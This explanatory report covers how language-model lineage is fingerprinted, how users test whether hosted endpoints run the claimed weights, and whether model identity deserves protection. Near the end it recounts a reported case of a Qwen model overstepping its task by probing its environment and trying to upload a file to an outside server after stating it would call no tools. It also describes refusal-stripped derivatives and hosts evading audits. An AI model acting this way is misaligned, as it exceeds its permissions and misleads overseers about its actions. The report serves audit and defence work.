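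The method was better at narrowing the search. Wu and colleagues used it to look for the parents of five of DeepSeek's small R1 models. It ranked the true parent in the top two of 33 candidates for all five models, but first for only one. It rated the Llama-based model, for instance, as slightly more similar to Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than to the base version DeepSeek had started from. The one parent it ranked first was the math version of Qwen2.5, which someone guessing from the model's size and tokenizer would have missed.

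### Fingerprints planted before release

All of these methods rely on natural fingerprints, which are unintended traits that a model acquires in training. Heron's developer could also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a secret phrase. No unrelated model would produce the phrase by accident, so a single correct answer from Osprey would be strong evidence that it was derived from Heron.

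A planted fingerprint can also show which of two related models is the ancestor. Natural fingerprints, such as matching weights, show only that the models are related. If Heron's developer can prove when it planted the phrase, Osprey must have got it from Heron or one of Heron's descendants.

The developer has to plant the fingerprint before release, so this method can't protect models that are already public. Fine-tuning and merging can also erase the secret answer. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) reports that two schemes of this type recovered the answer from only 52% and 58% of 48 derivatives. Using the fingerprint in public also reveals the secret, and anyone who has seen the question can then train their model to answer it differently.

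A newer type of planted fingerprint uses a statistical pattern instead of a phrase. A secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into "green" words, perhaps a quarter of the total, and "red" ones, and the developer trains the model to favour the green words slightly when it writes about a chosen subject or in a chosen language. To check a suspect, the developer counts the green words:

z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

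Here L is the number of words counted, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G the number of green words found. In 1,000 words with γ = 0.25, an unmarked model would use about 250 green words. A suspect model that used 300 would have a z of about 3.7, which an unmarked model would reach in roughly one in 10,000 samples of that length.

This pattern is harder to notice and to erase, but it can make the model's writing much worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a version of Llama 3.1 that carried such a pattern in its French. Its accuracy on French benchmarks had fallen only slightly, from 64% to 61%. When it wrote stories in French, however, its perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the average score another model gave the stories fell from 7.8 to 3.7.

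Hwang and colleagues propose favouring a green word only when its probability is close to that of the model's first choice. This weakens the signal in each answer, but the developer can combine the signal across many answers. A natural fingerprint avoids this trade-off between signal strength and answer quality because it doesn't require changing the model.

### Four methods from 2026

The table compares four recent methods, which differ in what the investigator needs to have. Their makers tested them on different models, so the results show roughly what each method can do but not which is best.

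| Method | What the investigator needs | Result | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer changes (Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*) | The suspect's internal activity | No errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | Survives 700 billion tokens of further training, pruning, quantisation and merging |
| Refusal direction (Xu and Sheng) | The suspect's internal activity | Matched all 76 derivatives to the right one of six families | Survives quantisation, fine-tuning and merging; much weaker after pruning |
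| Spectrum of the gate weights (He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*) | The weights, without running the model | On 29 pairs, related models scored at least 0.91 and unrelated ones at most 0.23 | Survives fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation |
| Likely next words (Wu and colleagues) | The words a service ranks highest | True parent in the top two for five of five models, first for one | Survives eight-bit quantisation well, four-bit less well |

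In Tang and colleagues' method, the investigator runs 200 texts through a model and records how strongly each layer changes the model's internal representation of the text, how this differs from the layer before, and how far the representation has moved in total. Shuffling the hidden units doesn't change these measurements. Related models had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.25 for unrelated ones.

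They also tested five older methods on the same models, with a threshold of 0.5. Two that compare weights flagged no unrelated models but missed 6–8% of the related ones. Heavy further training caused one of these two to miss Llemma, which it gave a similarity to Llama 2 of only 0.016. The other three, which compare internal activity, found every related pair but also flagged 71–100% of the unrelated ones.

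Tang and colleagues traced part of this failure to the popular similarity measure that all three methods use, which breaks down when there are few texts and many internal dimensions. It gave two sets of random noise, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula lowered this to 0.001, but seven real, unrelated models still had an average similarity of 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training itself makes models more alike internally. Raising the threshold would help only partly, because the scores of related and unrelated models overlapped. An investigator who used one of these methods without testing it on unrelated models could easily accuse an innocent company.

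The spectral method of He et al. also needs more testing on unrelated models. It reduces each model to eight numbers and compares two models by the squared correlation between their lists. Two lists of eight random numbers have a squared correlation above 0.5 about one time in 20, and the main test included too few unrelated pairs (14) to show how often unrelated real models exceed that level.

These methods survive ordinary changes, such as those made to save memory or teach a model a new task, but they can fail when someone tries to hide a model's origin. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues reported that attacks designed to evade detection had defeated ten fingerprinting schemes. So when a suspect model's makers had reason to hide its origin, a match is stronger evidence than a failure to match.

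### A relative is not the original

Developers judge a fingerprint by how well it survives changes to the model, so it can't certify that a model is unchanged. If it survives fine-tuning, it will be in Heron, the hobbyist's ForumMed, the volunteer's four-bit copy and a version that gives instructions for building weapons.

Xu and Sheng's method shows this most clearly, because it uses the part of a model that an uploader changes to remove refusals. They run harmful and harmless requests through a model, average its internal activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction represents the difference between a request the model should refuse and one it should answer. The directions of independently trained models have a similarity below 0.1, usually close to zero.

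When Xu and Sheng tested two models whose safety training someone had deliberately broken, similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, still far above their suggested threshold of 0.2. The method would therefore correctly place both in the original's family. A clinic that took this result as a guarantee of Heron's caution would be relying on a model that was no longer cautious.

Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop to 0.5 could itself be a sign of tampering, but innocent changes also lower the score. Several ordinary merges and fine-tuned models scored around 0.7, a distilled version of Llama 3.1 scored about 0.57 against its relatives, and a pruned one scored about 0.3. And in Han and Takahashi's tests, Sushi-Coder became less safe with hardly any change in its refusal pattern. The score can reasonably prompt further testing, but an investigator can't judge a model's safety from it.

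What a lineage test can prove depends on the claim:

- *"We trained Osprey ourselves."* A match with Heron refutes this. If there is no match, the claim may be true, or Osprey's makers may have hidden the connection well.
- *"This model is based on Heron."* Here a failure to match is the informative result. A seller who advertises descent from Heron has no reason to disguise it, so if a reliable test finds no trace of Heron, the seller is probably passing off an unrelated model.
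- *"This is Heron-8B, as its developer released it."* A failure to match refutes this as well. A match only rules out unrelated models, and the buyer still needs to compare the file with the developer's.

Lineage tests are most useful when someone hides which model theirs was derived from. They help less when an altered Heron appears under Heron's own name, because everyone involved already agrees that it descends from Heron.

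### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the Chinese company Huawei of concealing the origin of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei had released the model's weights and said it had developed the model itself, training it on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had built it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying parts of an ordinary model several times to form a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each word, and then training the result further.

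Their evidence came from a very simple fingerprint. In each layer, they measured the standard deviation (the spread around the average) of each of the four types of attention weights. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these numbers form one curve for each type. They then calculated how closely the curves of two models rose and fell together.

The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, and it was at least 0.867 for each of the four types. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The group separately examined the two models' feed-forward weights and found very similar curves there too. As a check, it looked at an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had openly made by upcycling, and that model's curves still resembled its parent's.

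Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation within days. It said that it had not made Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained its own innovations, and that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code from others and said it had followed the licences.

The similarity is striking, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for Miqu. Yoon and colleagues had no shuffled copies or other way to estimate how often unrelated models would reach a correlation of 0.927, so they could not calculate a p-value. Their 12 models are also a small sample for judging how unusual that correlation is. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the effective amount of data is even smaller. Two teams that used similar designs and training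 settings might get similar curves without sharing any weights. Correlations also varied widely among known relatives, from about 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family.

A test that compares individual hidden units would be more convincing, because similar training settings might produce similar averages but would not make thousands of units correspond one to one. A match would be very hard for Huawei to explain, but the lack of one would not clear the company. If the accusation were true, Pangu would have had about 17 times as much further training as Llemma, and nobody knows whether the units would still correspond after that much training.

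Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could lawfully have built on it if it kept the required notices. The dispute is about whether Huawei described its model honestly. A company accused of misdescribing a model's origin can offer better evidence than a denial by letting outsiders examine copies of the model saved early in training. A model trained from scratch starts as random numbers and at first can't form a sentence, whereas an upcycled model starts from another model's weights and can write from the beginning.

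## How can a user tell whether a hosted service runs the original?

A user can't be certain which model a hosted service runs from its answers alone. Statistical tests costing less than a dollar can catch many hosts that run a different or heavily changed model, but they also flag some honest hosts and can miss a small change in the model's values. Secure hardware can show exactly which weights a host has loaded, but only if the host agrees to use it.

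Suppose the clinic's triage assistant sends patients' symptom descriptions to the "heron-8b" endpoint. The host might instead be running a cheaper model or the hobbyist's ForumMed.

### Why asking the model fails

The simplest test is to ask the endpoint what it is. In the March 2026 survey *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a researcher had Claude send 32 prompts to each of 102 models. The prompts included "What is your name?", "hi" and Chinese versions of the same questions. More than a third of the models gave another model's name at least once (the post gives the count as both 36 and 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and DeepSeek in reply to another.

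A larger follow-up, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, found that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A single wrong name is therefore weak evidence that a host has swapped the model. Models probably give wrong names because they learn from web text that contains many conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants, and because some developers train on another model's answers.

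The researcher behind the first survey warned against calling all of this "identity confusion". Some personas move easily from one model to another and are arguably the same identity on different weights. Even if that is right, the clinic can't use the name a persona gives to determine which weights produced the answer.

A correct name is no more useful. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models about their identity 500 times each. The models gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also add a hidden instruction about the model's identity. In the study, instructions such as "You are LLaMA" made the answers of Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models much less reliable. Even without such an instruction, ForumMed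 would probably still call itself Heron, because nothing in the forum posts taught it another name.

### Comparing samples of answers

If the clinic has access to a trustworthy copy of Heron, it can compare that copy's answers with the endpoint's. But models generate words partly at random, so even two unmodified copies can give different answers to the same question. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses statistics to test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

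The tester sends each prompt about ten times to the endpoint and ten times to the trusted copy. A program then compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. From these counts it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(e, e′)] − 2E[k(r, e)]

Here k is the number of matching positions, r and r′ are two answers from the reference copy, e and e′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the endpoint and the reference copy run the same model, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer as much as it resembles another endpoint answer, so the MMD should be close to zero.

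For example, the tester writes "My chest hurts" and keeps the first three words of each answer. The reference copy answers "call a doctor" twice and "call an ambulance" twice. The endpoint answers "take some aspirin" twice and "take some rest" twice. Two reference answers match in 1.67 word positions on average, two endpoint answers match in 2.33, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer in none. The MMD is 1.67 + 2.33 − 0 = 4.

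To judge whether an MMD of 4 is large, the tester pools the eight answers and divides them into two new groups of four. If the endpoint runs the original model, the real grouping is no more likely than any other to give a high MMD. There are 35 ways to divide the answers, and only the real one gives an MMD as high as 4, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. In a real audit there are too many groupings to list, so a program tries perhaps 1,000 random ones.

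In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of models with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. This worked even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to change a model's output on subjects far from its training data.

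In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 as differing from Meta's released weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses. The group shared no results with any host before publication.

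These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies now. They also don't show whether a flagged host had compressed the model, set it up wrongly or run different weights. The results depended on the choice of prompts, since Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding and chat.

### What newer tests add

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest host could notice them and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint only once. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with a local copy of the genuine model, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by how predictable its words are to that copy.

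If the endpoint runs the original model, each answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order from most to least predictable, so about ten of the 100 answers should land in the least predictable tenth. If 30 do, the endpoint is probably running something else.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a changed model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate. The average rate was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 harmful questions and answers during the first pass. But for eight-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the average rate was about 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate.

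*A shared random seed.* Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of the randomness instead of averaging over it. A model gives every possible next word a score. Common software then adds random noise to each score and picks the word with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can recreate the noise and work out which word an honest host should have returned. The test measures how far the returned word fell short:

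gap = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for word i, gᵢ is the noise, T is the temperature (which sets how random the answers are), and c is the word the endpoint returned. Suppose T is 1 and Heron's scores are 2.0 for "call" and 1.5 for "take", with noise of 0.9 for "call" and 0.2 for "take". The totals are 2.9 and 1.7, so the endpoint should return "call". If it returns "take", the gap is 1.2.

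Hosts that run the original model still produce a few mismatches because different hardware rounds numbers differently, but more than 98% of tokens match exactly. A four-bit copy produces enough extra mismatches to be detected almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output.

Hosts would have to cooperate over the seed, but a tester can avoid needing their help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. Cai and colleagues compared whole answers at that setting, and none of the 100 answers from any host exactly matched the local copy's. DiFR avoids this problem by checking each word given the words the endpoint had already written, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

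Many hosts add their own instructions to every request, which changes the wording of answers without changing the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with their weights unchanged, adding each of three system messages, one of them a single space. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases (67%), and the rank test did so in eight (53%).

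Their own test made one mistake (7%), because it ignores wording. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. Each model's choices are stable, and the test told apart all 630 pairs from 36 models. It needs 1,000 requests, or 500 for a slightly less accurate version. A host could avoid detection by serving the genuine model for about half of all requests.

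Mixing models this way appeals to a dishonest host because replacing the model on one request in ten is much harder to catch than replacing it on every request, though it saves less money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, to distinguish it from full replacement.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for this case. The tester sends 200 prompts once each and measures how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the claimed model:

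z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, sₜ measures how improbable the returned token was, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that measure under the local copy. The program first adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch, which accounts for most legitimate differences in settings. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, API-TAIL gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, API-TAIL caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model Equality Testing and the rank test never caught a swap of this size once the researchers had set those tests' thresholds to tolerate the same differences that occur with honest endpoints. API-TAIL is weak at detecting swaps between closely related models. When Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform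 replaced Qwen3.8-27B in long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the endpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 | False alarms from hidden instructions |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights, to generate 100 local answers per prompt | 100 | False alarms from hidden instructions; misses most eight-bit copies |
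| DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | The weights, trusted software, and a shared seed or zero temperature | A few (about 300 tokens of output to catch a four-bit copy) | Needs control over the host's settings |
| AgentProv (Wang and colleagues) | A trusted copy or the developer's own service | 500 to 1,000 | Can miss a host that swaps only some requests |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights and a few minutes on a graphics processor | 200 | Can miss close relatives |

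Heron's published weights make all five tests possible. For a closed model, the only trustworthy reference is usually the developer's own service.

### Resellers that swap models

The clearest evidence that hosted services misname the models they run comes from resellers of well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for services that resell access to these models without documenting where their answers come from, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 research papers, and examined three in depth.

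Researchers tested eight models from each of the three resellers with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed the test. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and another reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

In tests on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the fingerprint wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the model they advertised. At that rate, on average, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm. But the known cases covered only three kinds of substitution, so the true error rate may be higher.

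Six of the 11 failures pointed to a smaller or less capable model, which suggests that the resellers wanted to save money. Four pointed to a larger or more capable one, such as a "GPT-5-mini" that resembled GPT-5. Those may be fingerprinting errors or substitutions made for a reseller's convenience. Six of the eight models audited were closed, so nobody outside the developer can fine-tune and re-upload them. The audit found no sign that anyone had tried to change a model's values.

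A service can pass a fingerprint test and perform much worse than the original. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one match was unusually weak. A clinic that relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues could not say what caused the drop, and they warn that an endpoint that passes today may run a different model later.

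### How Moonshot checks its hosts

Developers also have a reason to test other companies' endpoints, since users tend to blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI had this problem with its Kimi models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, tool calls from some hosts of Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents an early test as a way for customers to compare hosts on performance as well as cost and speed.

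Moonshot later released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about poor scores came from wrong settings, such as the temperature. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs five benchmarks, each chosen to expose a particular kind of fault. For example, a set of competition mathematics problems requires very long answers, which reveal memory errors and damage from compression that short answers hide. Anyone can compare a host's results with Moonshot's own, such as 98.4% on the mathematics problems. Moonshot did not release the coding benchmark, because it depends on a special test environment.

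The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a small clinic is unlikely to run it. Moonshot planned a public leaderboard, which would spare customers the work and put pressure on careless hosts. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release.

This is a sensible way to defend a model's name without a lawsuit or restrictions on who may host the model. Moonshot also benefits commercially, since it sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the standard. The bigger limitation is that the benchmarks measure ability, so a host that ran Kimi with its refusals removed might pass all of them. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could also recognise public benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

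### Faulty serving, substitution and altered values

A service may fail a test for an innocent reason, such as the host running the right weights badly. This can happen even when the host is the model's own developer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely words from being chosen, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. A service may also fail because the host has substituted another model under the original's name, or has altered the original's values by changing the model itself or adding instructions that override its caution.

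Each problem needs different evidence. A low score on ability tests, together with the host's settings, can reveal faulty serving. A fingerprint can suggest which model a host has substituted. To find altered values, the clinic has to ask the model about subjects where Heron's values matter, such as emergencies and weapons. The statistical tests in the table mostly show only that something differs, so the clinic should ask the host for an explanation before accusing it of fraud.

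### An "uncensored" Qwen with no named maker

Some hosts openly sell altered models but don't say who altered them. Wiro, a platform that sells access to AI models, offers "Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored" and warns that it may be more willing to answer sensitive requests than other chat models. But the address in the sample request is "qwen/qwen3-8-27b-uncensored", with "qwen" where model hubs usually put the maker's name. A programmer who saw only the address could easily think that Alibaba's Qwen team had released an uncensored version.

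The address also doesn't identify which altered model Wiro runs. Several people can remove refusals from the same Qwen model and get different results. One version might refuse almost nothing, while another might keep some refusals but give worse answers to ordinary questions.

A host can tell users which model it runs by giving a few details, as Featherless does in *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored* (2026). Featherless lists the model as "JonathanColetti/Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored", names Alibaba's model as its parent, says the maker reduced its refusals with Heretic, and states the precision at which it runs the model.

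The difference matters for testing because every endpoint test needs something to compare with. A customer of Featherless can download the named derivative and check whether the endpoint matches it. If a customer of Wiro compared the endpoint with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the test should find a difference, which the name already implies. To identify the derivative Wiro uses, the customer would have to guess candidates and test each one.

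Removing the word "uncensored" from the address would turn this into passing off, though a few dozen harmful requests would expose it.

### Why a small change of values can escape

Now suppose the host runs a version of Heron that someone has trained to play down chest pain but otherwise left unchanged. The endpoint tests would miss this change because hardly any of their prompts would involve chest pain. A benchmark missed PoisonGPT's false fact for much the same reason.

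If one ordinary request in 1,000 concerns chest pain, a sample of 200 contains 0.2 such requests on average. In the experiments with *API-TAIL*, the test flagged an endpoint only after it returned at least six to nine outlying answers. Sending more ordinary requests would help very little, because endpoints running the original also return outlying answers, so the threshold would have to rise with the sample size.

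Model Equality Testing averages over its prompts, so a difference on one prompt in 25 can easily disappear among the random variation on the other 24.

The altered answers may not look unusual either. "Take some rest and see how you feel" is a sentence that Heron might write to someone with a cold. A test that looks for surprising words could give it a low score, even though it is dangerous advice for someone with chest pain. This altered Heron would probably be closer to the original than Qwen3.6 is to Qwen3.8, and API-TAIL had trouble with that pair.

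A host can make the change even harder to detect by using the altered model only for some subjects. Zhu and colleagues' mathematical description of a dishonest host covers this case, but they did not test their method against a host that knew how the method worked.

The clinic can do much better by choosing its own prompts. It could describe medical emergencies the way its patients would and compare how often the endpoint and a trusted Heron advise urgent care. On ForumMed's model card, the rates were 88 and 96 out of 100, a difference of about two standard errors. If the rates were the same over 300 descriptions per model, the difference would be more than three and a half standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The clinic could also run Model Equality Testing on these prompts, since Gao and colleagues designed it for users to try on their own tasks.

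Even these prompts would miss an altered model that gave bad advice only when a patient mentioned a particular drug.

### Hardware that reports which weights it loaded

A hash detects even one changed weight, whatever subject the change affects. The clinic can't hash a file on someone else's server, but a trusted execution environment can do it there. This is the protected hardware behind attested training, and even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs inside. The check, called attestation, combines steps described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *Attestable Audit* (2026):

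1. The host starts an open-source model server inside the protected environment. The processor measures the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The graphics processor supplies its own signed report, and the two processors communicate over an encrypted link.
3. The server calculates the hash of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the signed evidence.
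4. The clinic's program checks the signatures, compares the software with its public source code, and compares the hash with the one that Heron's developer published.

The clinic must then send its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise the host could show the evidence from one machine and answer the requests from another.

Protection slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 processor, protection reduced output by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to normal commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

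The main obstacle is that customers can't turn on the hardware protection themselves. *From Models to Services* (2026) calls this limitation decisive, because the hardware can expose a dishonest host only if the host agrees to be checked. A later abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only tests "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends secure hardware instead. That judgment is fair for hosts determined to cheat, but most customers have no attested endpoint to choose, and software tests can still catch hosts that are careless or make little effort to hide what they run.

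Attestation also requires the customer to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and NVIDIA's scheme doesn't cover other companies' AI chips, such as Google's TPUs (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026). These environments are designed mainly to resist software attacks, but a host owns the machine and could tamper with it physically. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets through side channels, such as small differences in timing.

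A matching hash covers only the weights. If the host runs a four-bit version of Heron, the hash won't match the developer's, and the clinic must again ask whether the conversion was faithful. The host could also load the genuine weights and add an instruction to keep answers short and reassuring. To rule this out, the attested software would have to lock the instructions or show them to the customer.

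Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a given model produced an answer without requiring the user to trust a chip maker. They are still far too slow for everyday use. *FlashProve-Next* cites figures showing that the most efficient system known to the paper's authors takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes just to read the prompt. Such systems also prove the result of a simplified model that uses whole numbers, so an honest host whose software rounds differently may be unable to produce a proof.

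A clinic could require attestation in its contract with a host. If no host agrees, the clinic could download the signed release and run it on its own machine, since a model with eight billion weights is small enough for that.

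## Does a model's identity deserve protection for safety reasons?

Safety is a good reason to require people to label modified models as modified. It is a much weaker reason to let a developer decide who may use its model's name, because that extra control mostly protects the brand. Developers can offer the same arguments for both policies, so it matters whether each argument supports control over the name or only labeling.

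### A test result covers only the tested weights

The most direct argument for protection has three premises:

1. A safety test shows how one set of weights behaves.
2. A small change to the weights can change that behaviour a great deal.
3. People choose models by name and rely on the results published under it.

If a name also covers changed weights, some people will therefore rely on results that don't apply to the model they run.

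Han and Takahashi's tests of public derivatives support the claim about small changes. It is harder to show that people rely on a model's safety results. Many never look at them, and someone who chose Heron-8B because it was free has not relied on them. But the clinic's patients depend on Heron's caution even if nobody at the clinic has read those results.

A derivative can be as safe as the original, or safer, and its maker can show this by rerunning the tests on it. The safety argument therefore supports linking each test result to the weights that were tested, but not treating the developer's weights as the only trustworthy ones.

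### Finding and fixing the cause of an incident

Xu and Sheng argue that when a fine-tuned model produces harmful content, it is hard to tell who is responsible without knowing which models it was derived from. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many people in several countries, any of whom can introduce harmful behaviour. False names prolong the harm because they make it harder to repair a fault, which requires finding the step that caused it and warning everyone whose model shares that step.

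Suppose the triage assistant tells a patient to stop taking heart medication. The cause could be the developer's training, the hobbyist's forum posts, the volunteer's compression or the product maker's hidden instructions. Everyone who runs a descendant of Heron needs a warning if the developer's training caused the advice, but only users of ForumMed and its copies need one if the forum posts did. When ForumMed circulates as "Heron-8B", a warning issued under that name alarms users of the genuine model, who have nothing to fix.

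This is also the main safety reason to object to concealing a model's origin. If the fault is in Heron's own weights, Osprey has it too, but Osprey's customers will ignore a warning about Heron because they don't know it applies to them.

Tracing a harmful release often allows only a warning, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can still slow the release's spread by halting downloads, and make it disappear sooner by offering a safer replacement. To do either, the developer must know which release is at fault.

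### What Cohere's report on Qwen shows about evidence

*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October 2026, describes how Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. The model's task, from a Microsoft security benchmark, was to write a rule that detects a malicious download. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model instead inspected temporary files, the available tools and the network settings, then issued a command to upload a fixed test string. It had written in its reasoning that it would call no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

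Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. One clean run is almost no evidence about something so rare. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a command and had it write the rest, hundreds of times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that 23% to 36% of these completions targeted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Because Cohere started each command, these figures don't measure how often the model would start a network command itself.

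The German article *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists further objections. The published record is a single run that ends before the result of the upload command. The 64 addresses the model generated in follow-up tests included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as Alibaba's. Nobody had run Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek in the same environment for comparison. Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers, and it used the post to call for government rules on where models come from.

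None of these objections is about which file Cohere ran, and there is no sign that it ran anything other than Alibaba's release. But someone who reports misconduct by a model with so many copies has to establish which one they ran. People had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by late October. The Qwen team's own eight-bit version is called "Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-FP8", and another publisher's conversion has almost the same name, "Qwen3.8 Flash Next fp8".

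Compressing a model to lower precision could matter too. The smallest version in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* guide takes up 75 gigabytes instead of 355 and has a "top-1" accuracy of 80%, which apparently means that its most likely next word matches the full model's four times in five. Compression that changes this many words could easily create or remove a habit that appears once in 100,000 calls. Willison (2026) set a good example in his August review, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, by naming the two compressed files he had used, of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes, so readers know which versions his impressions describe.

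Before anyone ascribes conduct to an original model, a report should include the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Repository, revision and hash of every file | Shows whether the model was the original or a derivative |
| Precision, and who made the conversion | Compression may have caused the behaviour |
| Chat template, hidden instructions and available tools | Each can cause behaviour that the weights alone would not |
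| Serving software, temperature and random seed | Other people need them to repeat the run |
| Full transcript, with the result of each command | Separates what the model did from what it attempted |
| Number of runs, including uneventful ones | Gives a rate |
| Results for the original and for unrelated models on the same task | Shows whether the behaviour is peculiar to this model |

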